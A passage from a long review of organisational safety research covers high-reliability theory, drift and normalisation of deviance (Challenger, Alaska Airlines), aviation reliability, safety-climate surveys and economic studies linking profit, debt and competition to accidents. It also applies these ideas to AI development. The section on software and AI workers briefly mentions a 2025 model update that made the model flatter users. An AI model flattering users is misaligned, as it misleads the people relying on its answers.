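While Perrow looked at accidents, another group of researchers looked at organisations that seemed to avoid them. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and Karlene Roberts studied US air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later helped to turn the findings into a list of habits. In high-reliability organisations, people:

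- look for small failures;
- distrust simple explanations;
- pay close attention to the work as it happens;
- prepare to recover from surprises;
- defer to whoever has the most relevant experience.

*High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of high reliability theory. The theory's supporters believe that a well-designed organisation can make up for human weaknesses and act more rationally than its members could alone. The leaders of such an organisation put safety first, pay for backups, let people on the spot make decisions, and learn from mistakes.

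If this theory is right, safety should vary with management even among companies that use the same technology. Norms should be strongest in industries whose leaders can afford constant training and spare capacity. The theory is more hopeful than Perrow's because any industry could in principle copy these practices.

The organisations studied may have been easier to run safely than they looked. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. The researchers who studied the carriers observed them in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft. Neither the navy nor air traffic control had to compete for customers, so these cases are little help in judging whether such habits survive commercial pressure.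 And because the researchers chose organisations with good records, they could not tell whether less successful ones had the same habits.

Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls in an organisation that should have been highly reliable if any could be, since it had disciplined staff, a large budget and an overwhelming reason to avoid mistakes. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes one from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. When the alert began, an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch. The base armed other missiles there with nuclear warheads, then fired the test missile on schedule, when the Soviet Union might have mistaken it for an attack.

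In 1968, a bomber crashed near the early-warning base at Thule in Greenland. It had been circling so that its crew could report whether the base was still standing if communications failed. Had it hit the base, the crash itself could have cut communications and looked like an attack. Sagan used cases like this to argue that backups can create new dangers.

Perrow reports that Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Leveson and colleagues reply that the military close calls Sagan described could reflect either luck or robust defences. That is a fair point about the close calls, since no weapon detonated. But Sagan also found that training was often ineffective and that organisations often failed to learn from accidents, because rival groups were protecting their own interests. Learning is central to the high-reliability theory, so this finding counts against it regardless of how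 close the military came to disaster.

### How standards slip

Rasmussen explains how an organisation can become dangerous without anyone deciding to make it so. People have some freedom in how they do their jobs. Managers use that freedom to cut costs, because a company that spends too much will fail, and workers use it to find easier methods. Both changes tend to move the work towards the point where accidents happen.

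Backup safeguards hide this movement. If a plant has several safeguards and a crew neglects one of them, nothing happens, so nobody notices. Whether the lapse is dangerous depends on what people elsewhere have done to the other safeguards. Before the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, staff in different parts of the business had separately allowed extra passengers, overloaded trucks and a rushed timetable. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see how it combined with the others.

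According to Rasmussen, safety culture campaigns counter the drift towards unsafe practice only while someone keeps them up. Wider safety margins may not last either, because people adapt and use them up. He preferred to show staff where the limits are and let them practise working near them. We should therefore expect norms to decay fastest where competition is fierce and lapses have no visible effect. A building firm can count its injuries every year, and airlines can learn from each crash. Nuclear operators can't rely on learning from meltdowns, so they have to work out in advance which safeguards matter and keep checking them.

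The best-known example of drift is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" to explain it. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) recounts the events that led to the accident. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets against hot gas. Engineers had found erosion on the rings after 14 of the previous 24 missions, including nine of the last ten, and damage to some of the backup rings. NASA, the US space agency, classed the rings as a part whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill its crew. This was supposed to restrict launches, but managers kept waiving the restriction because earlier shuttles had returned safely. One manager said afterwards that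 erosion was "accepted and indeed expected", so NASA no longer treated it as a problem to solve before the next flight.

The forecast for the launch was about −1°C. Engineers at the contractor, Thiokol, feared that the rings would not seal in the cold, but they did not have enough test data below 12°C to settle the question. NASA's leaders did not accept missing data as a reason to wait, so the burden of proof moved to the engineers, who had to provide evidence of danger.

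NASA made a similar mistake even after the Challenger disaster. The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 after a piece of foam insulation punctured its wing. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem only months before the accident. NASA has no shareholders, so budgets and schedules can be enough to cause drift without a profit motive.

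Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers that apply Vaughan's idea to dangerous work. Fourteen were about healthcare and nine about energy and process industries. The other ten covered fields such as rail, aviation and firefighting, or no particular industry. Production pressure was a common theme, including in 11 of the healthcare papers. Some clinicians, for example, disconnected a patient's monitors before the end of an operation to free the room sooner. Growing used to risk was a theme in eight of the nine energy and process papers but only three of the healthcare ones.

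This is weak evidence of how common the process is, because the reviewers searched for papers that already used the idea, and most of these offered theory or reinterpreted old cases. Perrow identifies a more general weakness of accident research. Investigators who find two suspicious conditions at a wrecked plant rarely look for plants that had the same conditions but no accident. Departures from the rules are normal almost everywhere, and many are sensible, since work can depend on them. Rasmussen notes that civil servants can strike by following every rule.

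Standards can also slip with official approval. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, describes the history of an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed into the Pacific in 2000. A large screw and nut in the tail, which controlled the aircraft's pitch, had worn out. The manufacturer had originally advised greasing them every 300 to 350 flight hours, but the interval grew in small steps:

| Year | Flight hours between greasings |
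|---|---|
| Mid-1960s (manufacturer's advice) | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 |

The interval between checks for wear also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550, and the regulator agreed to the changes. Dekker argues that every step looked reasonable because it was small and the previous one had done no visible harm. The savings were immediate and easy to measure, but nobody could measure the added risk. Because the long intervals had become the rule, mechanics had no reason to report them as incidents, and a reporting scheme like the ones in aviation that Reason praised would have missed them. Drift was probably not the only cause, however. The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled service, so someone may also have skipped the work or done it badly.

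This case shows a weakness in the theory of drift. The steps that led to a crash are easy to trace afterwards, but airlines also extend maintenance intervals without crashes, and nobody can say beforehand which extension will lead to one. The theory also does not explain why airlines as a group became much safer while they were competing on price.

### Why airliners became so reliable

In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist Downer (2017) starts from US regulators' requirement that each safety-critical system on an airliner run for an average of at least a billion hours between failures. Engineers would have to run one system without a failure for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate this by testing. Testing many copies at once would help, but not enough.

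Engineers get round this by using backups. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance of both failing together is 1 in 100 million. But the failures may not be independent. Birds fly in flocks, so they may hit both engines at once, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. No test or model captures every such connection, and over a billion hours even very obscure ones matter. This should make the official calculations unreliable, but airliners have flown long enough to check them, and the calculations have usually proved right.

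Downer's explanation is that the industry relies mainly on experience, not on these calculations. A new airliner is so similar to earlier ones that regulators can judge it by their record. Manufacturers also investigate failures at great expense and correct the cause. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1953 and 1954, for example, investigators found that stress had built up at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had failed to reveal. Such lessons are often so specific that they become useless if the design changes too much, which gives manufacturers a reason to be cautious. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

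The supersonic airliner Concorde illustrates the risk of departing from familiar designs. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash. One crash is a small sample, but if Concorde had been as safe as the main US domestic airlines were in 1977–86, the chance of even one fatal crash in that many flights would have been less than half a per cent.

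Nuclear operators can't learn in the same way. There were only about 400 working reactors in 2011, and their designs differed widely. After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts elsewhere said their own plants were too different for the accidents to be relevant. Downer notes that this reasoning also makes other plants' good records weaker evidence of safety. He cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, a far higher rate than official assessments had predicted.

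It is hard to give stability so much of the credit, because accident rates in Savage's figures fell steeply when jets, a major innovation, arrived in the 1960s. Perrow points out that a jet engine is simpler than a piston engine. A new technology can therefore improve safety greatly if it removes sources of failure. Stability may matter more for the later gains, when the remaining faults are rare and hard to find.

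Those gains took decades and cost a great deal. Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators could never fully enforce the necessary restraint in design, because no rule can define exactly when a modification becomes a new design. Managers had to give up attractive innovations that they couldn't prove were dangerous, and he fears Boeing has lost that commitment. They had a commercial reason to do so, since even a reputation for unreliability can ruin an aircraft maker. Few other industries have failures as clear, products as similar and as strong a reason to delay innovations.

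### Products that change every few months

Some software and AI models change every few months, but each version can still get heavy use. A million copies of a program running day and night would log about 2.2 billion hours in three months, more than most aircraft types are likely to accumulate. Those hours make the next version safer only if someone notices the failures, finds their causes and can still apply the lessons. If a company releases a new version every three months, a year-long investigation will end too late to inform the next four versions.

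Large numbers of identical copies are dangerous because they all share the same faults. An airline can ground a fleet after the first crash, but every copy of a program may fail on the same day. Fast change also makes drift harder to recognise, because there may be no settled standard to compare current practice with. At NASA, engineers could at least compare the eroded O-rings with the original design, which allowed for no erosion.

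Developers could still borrow part of aviation's method by keeping the most safety-critical parts of a product unchanged while they alter the rest. They could also try new parts first where failure does little harm, as aircraft makers did by letting the military use them first. But a company that does this alone may lose customers to its rivals, as with other costly precautions.

### What professionals would have to give up

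People often urge hospitals to copy aviation. Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005), in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, doubt that borrowing its checklists and reporting schemes would be enough. They compared the risk of a fatal accident in several kinds of work:

| Activity | Approximate risk each time |
|---|---|
| Complex heart surgery on children | 1 in 100 |
| Surgery in general | 1 in 10,000 |
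| Large chemical companies in France | 1 in 100,000 |
| Anaesthesia for healthy patients | 1 in 1 million |
| Civil aviation, nuclear power and European railways | less than 1 in 1 million |

The units differ, so only the large gaps mean much. Amalberti and colleagues compared the safer activities with the more dangerous ones and found five changes that the safest industries had accepted.

The most basic requirement for safety is a limit on performance. Climbers who have reached the top of more than three of the highest Himalayan peaks are among the best in the world, but their risk of death is above 1 in 30 because they keep attempting harder climbs. Next, professionals have to give up some autonomy. Airline captains lost some authority when airlines trained crews to work as teams, as did nuclear operators after Three Mile Island.

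The third change is for professionals to become interchangeable. Passengers don't ask who is flying the plane. Patients rarely choose their anaesthetist, but they often choose their surgeon by name. An anaesthetist follows a standard practice that any colleague could take over, whereas a surgeon sells an individual skill. The fourth change is for senior leaders to settle conflicts over safety. As accidents become rarer, the public becomes less forgiving of those that still happen, and staff may protect themselves with rules that push the risk onto colleagues. The last change is to simplify the system.

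This list conflicts with high-reliability theory, which credits safety to skilled people who can depart from a foolish rule. The two views may apply to different kinds of work. Amalberti and colleagues say that standard practice needs stable conditions, which a pharmacy has and an emergency operating room does not. However, their evidence can't establish whether strict rules made aviation safe or whether aviation could adopt strict rules because its work had already become predictable.

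Each change also has a drawback. Tighter rules on blood donation cut the risk of passing on HIV and hepatitis tenfold, but they excluded many donors, and a patient in shock may die if no blood is available. Amalberti and colleagues therefore suggest that medicine may divide in two. Routine care could become extremely safe by accepting all these limits, while surgeons attempting daring rescues would keep taking risks that no airline would accept.

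## Surveys of workers in aviation, medicine, software and AI

Amalberti and colleagues argued that airline pilots have given up more of their autonomy than surgeons. If so, the two professions' views of authority and of their own limits should differ. Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich (2000), in *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation*, asked both groups the same 23 questions, changing the wording only to suit the workplace.

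### Pilots and surgeons

More than 30,000 pilots from 40 airlines in 25 countries answered over a period of 15 years. The medical sample consisted of 851 operating-theatre staff in the United States, Israel and three European countries, and 182 intensive-care staff from one American hospital. The response rate among pilots averaged 45 per cent and ranged from 15 to over 90 per cent. It was 59 per cent in intensive care and ranged from 40 to 100 per cent in the operating theatres.

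Only 26 per cent of pilots agreed with the statement "Even when fatigued, I perform effectively during critical times", compared with 70 per cent of consultant surgeons. Almost all the pilots (the article gives both 94 and 97 per cent) rejected the statement that junior staff should not question the decisions of senior staff, but only 55 per cent of consultant surgeons did.

Surgeons account for much of this contrast. Among consultant anaesthetists, 47 per cent thought they performed well when tired, and intensive-care staff rejected strict hierarchy about as often as pilots. Surgeons also rated their teamwork more highly than their colleagues did. Among consultant surgeons, 64 per cent reported a high level of teamwork with other consultant surgeons, but only 28 per cent of surgical nurses and 10 per cent of trainee anaesthetists said the same about working with them.

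People who feel free to question a superior may still be unable to talk about their own mistakes. More than half of the intensive-care staff found mistakes difficult to discuss, and a third did not acknowledge making any. The staff said many errors went unmentioned because of concern for personal reputation (76 per cent), the threat of lawsuits (71 per cent) or possible discipline by licensing boards (64 per cent). The US reporting scheme for pilots was designed to remove the fear of discipline by a licensing body.

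The pilots' answer on fatigue is less certain than it looks. In *On error management*, published on the same day, Helmreich (2000) wrote that most of the 30,000 pilots believed they performed effectively when tired. Some of the discrepancy may arise because Sexton and colleagues left out pilots from Latin America and Asia, where they had surveyed no hospitals. They also called their medical results preliminary because they had so few hospitals.

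### Naval aviators and hospital staff

Two later studies compared safety climate in hospitals and US naval aviation. Safety climate is how staff see their organisation's commitment to safety at a particular moment, while safety culture is more lasting. For each question, the researchers counted the "problematic" answers, meaning those suggesting the organisation lacked a good safety climate.

David Gaba and colleagues published the first comparison in 2003, and Singer (2003) describes it in *Stanford-VA Palo Alto Survey Examines Health Care Workers’ Attitudes Toward Safety*. Singer and other colleagues published the second in 2010.

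| | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time of surveys | 1998–2001 | about 2007 |
| Hospitals | 15 in California | 67 across the US, plus 30 for veterans |
| Hospital response rate | nearly 50% | 41%, and 50% in veterans' hospitals |
| Naval response rate | 80–85% | 82% |
| Matched questions | 23 | 16 |
| Problematic answers | 18% in hospitals, 6% in the Navy | about three times as common in hospitals |

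On some questions in the first comparison, problematic answers were up to 12 times as common in hospitals. About a third of hospital staff expected no reward for acting quickly on a serious mistake, and almost as many expected to be disciplined if someone discovered their mistake. These hospitals were already trying to improve patient safety, so the average hospital may have been worse. Staff in operating rooms and emergency departments, whose work is most like flying, gave more problematic answers than other hospital workers. In the second comparison, however, one hospital did as well as the Navy on average, so the gap is not inevitable.

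Naval aviators are an imperfect stand-in for airline pilots because they have no paying passengers or competitors and crash more often. *An Assessment of the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Mishap Risk* (O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues, 2011) reports 1.5 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours for US naval aviation between 2000 and 2009, against 0.2 for US commercial aviation. Military flying is more dangerous whatever the crews' attitudes, but these figures show that an organisation can have an excellent safety climate and still have many accidents.

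### What the gap may mean

Training probably explains part of the difference. Sexton and colleagues took their 23 questions from a questionnaire that airlines had used to plan teamwork training for crews and to check whether it changed pilots' attitudes. Pilots had therefore spent years learning the views it measured, while most surgeons had not. The training also seems to have changed behavior, since Sexton and colleagues report that the changes in attitude matched changes in how crews acted in the cockpit.

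In *Culture Counts*, Ciavarelli (2008) similarly attributes the Navy's advantage to some 60 years of studying possible failures and involving leaders in preventing them. He helped design the naval questionnaire and founded a company that does this kind of work, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

A second explanation is that pilots share the danger with their passengers, as Hudson (2003) points out in *Applying the lessons of high risk industries to health care*. A surgeon's mistake rarely endangers the surgeon. This explanation is plausible, but Hudson's account of the oil industry suggests it is not a full one. Oil workers were in danger too, yet for many years the industry had a macho culture that treated fatal accidents as part of the business. Hudson credits its later improvement mainly to formal safety management, which the law began to require after an explosion on the Piper Alpha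 platform killed 167 people in 1988. Intensive-care staff, who face little of their patients' danger, were also as willing as pilots to question their seniors.

Professional identity may matter more than the employer. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation* (O'Connor, O'Dea and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 23 studies, including a survey of 1,308 Australian pilots. Pilots on scheduled services, charter flights and jobs such as crop spraying gave similar answers. The Australian investigators concluded that pilots had a single safety climate wherever they worked, but only 26 per cent of those approached had replied. In another of the studies, 464 people from across New Zealand's aviation industry did not think their employers placed much importance on safety culture.

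One explanation is that naval aviators know which answers the Navy expects, or don't think much about the questions. In *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys*, O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues (2011) examined 110,014 completed copies of the naval questionnaire from 2000 to 2009. They set aside nine of its 61 statements, mostly because of how people responded to them. On more than half of the copies, the respondent gave the same rating to at least 40 of the remaining 52 statements. The Navy began timing the survey in 2006, and about half of the timed copies took less than ten minutes, or under ten seconds a statement.

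Five statements in the questionnaire were worded so that agreement signalled a problem, such as one that began "I am not comfortable reporting a safety violation". Respondents gave unfavourable answers to these 16 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent overall. O'Connor and colleagues suspect that the wording confused people. If some aviators were agreeing with everything, their favourable answers to the other statements would make the Navy look safer than they felt it was.

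Answers became more uniform after October 2004, when the Navy made the survey compulsory. This casts some doubt on the second comparison with hospitals, where taking part was voluntary. But the difference was already about threefold in the first comparison, when naval aviators could still decline, so compulsion can't be the main cause of the gap.

Rank also affects the answers. Ciavarelli found that senior naval officers rated safety much higher than junior ones, and that managers in civil aviation, aerospace and health care did the same. In the hospitals Singer surveyed, front-line workers were almost twice as likely as senior managers to think that senior managers did not clearly understand the risks to patients. A company that surveys only its managers will therefore overrate its safety climate.

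### Software and AI workers

Studies of software and AI workers tend to ask about ethical concerns, including privacy and fairness as well as accidents. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what concerns they had and what they felt they could do about them.

Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The companies' ethics policies were only loosely connected to their practices. Ethics workers had little formal authority and weak support from leaders. They had to win over colleagues through persuasion and personal charisma, in companies that prioritised products and the metrics used to judge them. Raising ethical concerns often put these workers at high personal risk, which could be greatest for people from marginalised groups.

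These workers could raise concerns but could not make anyone act on them. The same was true of the testers who had doubts about the 2025 OpenAI update that made its model flatter users. Singer reports that some hospitals also had this difficulty when they set up telephone lines for safety suggestions and could not respond to all the calls. The number of calls soon fell, because staff had learned that calling achieved nothing.

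*Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) presents a newer questionnaire for people in computing. It includes separate statements that computing institutions have processes for handling ethical concerns and that the relevant institutions would properly address such reports. An engineer could easily agree with the first statement and disagree with the second.

This research doesn't establish that software workers have less say over safety than pilots do. Ali and colleagues studied people whose job was to press for change, and such people probably meet more resistance than the average engineer. Their research shows how companies can frustrate ethics staff, but not how often it happens. Open letters from AI company employees can't replace a survey, since only people who agree with a letter sign it. The naval survey also covers aviators' views of their own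 command, while the computing questionnaire covers views of institutions in general, and a programmer might trust her manager but not the industry.

### Whether the answers predict accidents

A safety survey is most useful if organisations with worse scores go on to have more accidents. Ciavarelli reports this pattern in naval units. The lowest-scoring quarter had 94 accidents over two years, compared with 49 in the highest-scoring quarter. But these counts are unadjusted, and some kinds of naval flying are much more dangerous than others.

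O'Connor and colleagues ran a stricter test in their study of mishap risk. They kept only the 23,442 questionnaires that people had taken more than ten minutes to complete, and the 12 statements that drew varied answers. They checked whether a squadron's answers over a period of up to nine months predicted a serious accident afterwards, allowing for aircraft type. Only three of the 12 statements had predictive value, and it was limited. The table shows how often a serious accident followed, depending on how strongly the squadron agreed with each one.

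| Statement, in brief | Lower three-quarters of squadrons | Quarter that agreed most |
|---|---|---|
| My command closely monitors whether crews are qualified to fly | 14.1% | 10.4% |
| We believe safety is an integral part of all flight operations | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Persistent rule-breakers will seriously jeopardise their careers | 10.1% | 22.6% |

The differences in the first two rows are in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. The third is in the opposite direction. Squadrons that most expected rule-breakers to be punished had more than twice as many accidents, and the same is true among fighter and other tactical squadrons alone (26 per cent against 11). O'Connor and colleagues take this as a sign that blame and punishment do not help. The pattern could also arise if commanders threaten punishment more often where crews are already taking risks.

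Accidents can also change survey answers. O'Connor and colleagues discuss an earlier study of 147 naval squadrons in which safety scores tended to be higher after minor and moderately serious accidents, perhaps because commanders had responded by paying more attention to safety. A high score might therefore mean that a squadron recently had an accident.

Airlines can hardly check survey scores against accidents, because they have too few. In their review of aviation surveys, O'Connor and colleagues found that most studies had not tried to check scores against any measure of safety performance. One exception surveyed 166 ground staff from three companies at a Spanish airport, and its scores agreed with the ratings of 29 experts. The reviewers suggest that airlines could use other safety records, such as voluntary incident reports and flight data.

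Shaw (2023), in *Development of a safety culture model and measure*, acknowledges that some earlier questionnaires in the nuclear industry also lacked strong validity, meaning that they might not measure safety culture accurately or predict safety well. Shaw works for Britain's nuclear regulator, which commissioned a new questionnaire from the University of Manchester. The researchers tested it on 3,480 people at 15 of the 17 organisations that run Britain's nuclear sites. Organisations that inspectors rated as safer scored significantly higher. This is better evidence than most safety surveys have, but inspectors and staff may both be responding to the same signs of a well-run plant, and their agreement does not show that either group can predict accidents.

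Other industries may adapt the British questionnaire, but Shaw warns that it could give inaccurate results unless researchers test it again in each new setting. This would be especially difficult at an AI company. A pilot and an airline manager will usually agree on what counts as an unsafe landing, but two AI researchers may disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is a hazard. Both could truthfully answer that their company deals with every safety problem they report, while counting different things as safety problems.

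## Statistical studies of profit, competition and accidents

Economists have studied whether commercial pressure affects safety by comparing companies' accounts with their accident records. A simple comparison between profitable and unprofitable companies can mislead, because bad management may cause both losses and accidents, or the accidents may cause the losses. Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to financial trouble, so the reliability of a study depends on how well it deals with these other explanations.

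### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She asked whether an airline's operating margin, its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, predicted its accident rate in the following year. Looking at the previous year's profit makes it less likely that the accidents caused the losses. In her model:

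expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors included the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and whether it flew in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. Rose also controlled for anything that affected every airline in a given year, such as better technology.

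She estimated b at −0.97. By that estimate, if an airline's margin rose by 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation), its accident rate would fall by about 7 per cent, from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Accidents were rare even then, and the average airline had a fatal one only about once in six years.

Rose's stronger evidence comes from comparing each airline with itself in more and less profitable years. The estimated effect of profit on safety became larger and more precise. If the effect had arisen because some airlines had good managers who kept them both profitable and safe, it should have shrunk in this comparison.

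The effect was mainly among smaller airlines. When Rose compared each airline with itself over time, the same rise in margin went with about 19 per cent fewer accidents at small airlines, 13 per cent fewer at medium-sized ones and 5 per cent fewer at large ones. The figure for large airlines is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The differences are clearer in reports of less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986, but airlines have some discretion over what they report. Rose suggests that the effect may be weaker at the largest airlines because they can raise money more easily or because the regulator watches them more closely.

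Savage describes two later studies. One, of 30 US airlines from 1980 to 2002, found much the same pattern. The other, of 120 Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987, found that higher profits went with more accidents among the smaller airlines. But small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, and those whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety records than the rest. Profit may be a poor measure of financial strain, because an airline that neglects maintenance will look more profitable for a while.

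### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Workplace injuries are common enough to give much larger samples. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records from 25,380 workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22 per cent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 per cent higher the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5 per cent higher.

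These figures come from comparing each workplace with itself over time, after allowing for changes in its industry and state. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. Companies with little cash also had more injuries, but that link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself.

A company may still borrow for reasons that also affect safety. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow but had little to do with safety, and compared those companies' workplaces with similar ones elsewhere. The table gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

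| Event | Workplaces affected | Effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary US tax cut on foreign profits brought home, 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer as cash rose | These companies may have differed in unrecorded ways |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of companies with much debt falling due | 11.9% more as cash fell | Injury trends in the two groups already differed |
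| Swings in the oil price, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% fewer as cash rose | Only 150 workplaces, at 19 companies |

Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that the tax cut and the credit crisis changed cash flow by less than a third of a standard deviation, so the observed change in injuries was only a few per cent. In one of their two statistical models, the tax result was also not statistically distinguishable from zero when they compared workplaces only within the same industry. Still, the results for all three events go in the same direction, and the events mostly affected different companies. Any explanation other than money would have to account for the same pattern appearing three times.

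Pressure from lenders can also make work less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke the terms of their loans, which gives creditors more power over them, and finds that the resulting pressure to cut costs harmed workers' safety. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that it counted violations, not injuries. A company can save money on training or supervision without breaking a rule that an inspector would notice.

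### Companies that only just meet their forecasts

A company can be under pressure even when it isn't short of money. Stock-market analysts publish profit forecasts, and investors may punish even a small shortfall. eBay's share price fell by 22 per cent after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent a share below the forecast. The accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel give this example in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), which summarises their study of whether such pressure leads to injuries.

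Caskey and Ozel compared injury rates at companies that met or narrowly beat earnings forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. They used more than 35,000 annual workplace records from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just met forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. The first rate is about 12 per cent higher. After they allowed for other differences between companies and periods, the gap was between 5 and 15 per cent.

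Two patterns suggest how pressure to meet profit forecasts could lead to injuries. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and oversight. They were also higher where each employee produced more, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. The main doubt is that managers who just meet forecasts may also differ from other managers in ways that the accounts do not show. A general boom is a less likely explanation, because it should have helped companies to beat their forecasts comfortably.

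The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised the cost of compensating workers, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. This fits Savage's model, in which companies take more care when accidents cost them more. Caskey and Ozel left out regulated companies because outsiders already oversee their safety, so the result may not apply to industries like aviation.

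Analysts may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where unions and internal controls are weak. Managers of these companies were more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. Managers can be tempted to cut corners to meet analysts' forecasts, but analysts' questions make the consequences harder to hide.

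### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Before the late 1990s, most US nuclear plants belonged to local monopolies that charged prices set by state regulators. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money quickly.

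The law limits what a reactor owner can lose in a disaster. In 2010, an operator had to carry $375 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, the industry would pay up to about $112 million per reactor into a common fund. With 104 reactors, this came to about $11.6 billion, and the government would cover any claims beyond it. The arrangement weakens each operator's motive to prevent a catastrophe, but it gives every operator a direct financial interest in the safety of the others.

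Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, compared reactors that changed hands with those that did not, before and after the transfers. She used records kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, and found improvements on all five of her measures:

| Measure | Estimated change after transfer |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% |
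| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | −25% |
| Average exposure per worker | −18% |

The estimates for the first three measures are imprecise because such events are rare, but Hausman could rule out even a moderate increase. The transferred plants also ran more of the time, which gave them more chances to have an incident. Per unit of electricity generated, the improvement was larger, and it was statistically significant for shutdowns and enforcement actions. Her published article, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), reaches the same conclusion.

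Hausman's explanation is that an idle reactor loses a great deal of money. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run. She cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for plants that burn fossil fuels, which often set the market price. At a price of 4.05 cents, a 1,000-megawatt reactor gives up about $450,000 for each day it is stopped. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers, but an owner in a competitive market had to bear it. Competition therefore made good maintenance more valuable to the owner, and some of the work that prevents shutdowns also prevents accidents.

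Economic theory could not have predicted this result with confidence. Maintenance may require a shutdown, so an owner eager to keep selling power might postpone it. Regulated utilities were freer to pass on the cost of precautions, which should have made them more careful, but they could also pass on the cost of failures, and this second effect seems to have been stronger here.

Before the transfers, the plants that changed hands and those that did not had similar trends in safety, and Hausman found no significant difference between their records. State politics also largely determined which plants changed hands. The comparison is therefore less likely to be misleading because safer plants were the ones transferred. Some owners may have repaired their plants to attract a buyer, in which case the improvement would result from the sale rather than from competition afterwards.

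A larger problem is that nobody can observe the risk of a meltdown directly. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer fires and sudden shutdowns are also less likely to have a disaster. On a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) adds that competition probably helped only because a strong regulator could close an unsafe plant. An owner that expects to shut a plant soon may skip repairs, since it has few future profits to protect.

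### Racing to publish

The best measurements of how much care people sacrifice for speed come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when teams collected their data and deposited their results. The archive also scores how well each proposed structure fits the experimental evidence, and these scores don't depend on how well a team writes up its work.

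Hill and Stein examined 20,434 protein structures. They used facts available before a project began, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how many citations the result would receive. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. The higher-ranked projects were about 60 per cent more likely to involve a race between teams. They finished more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

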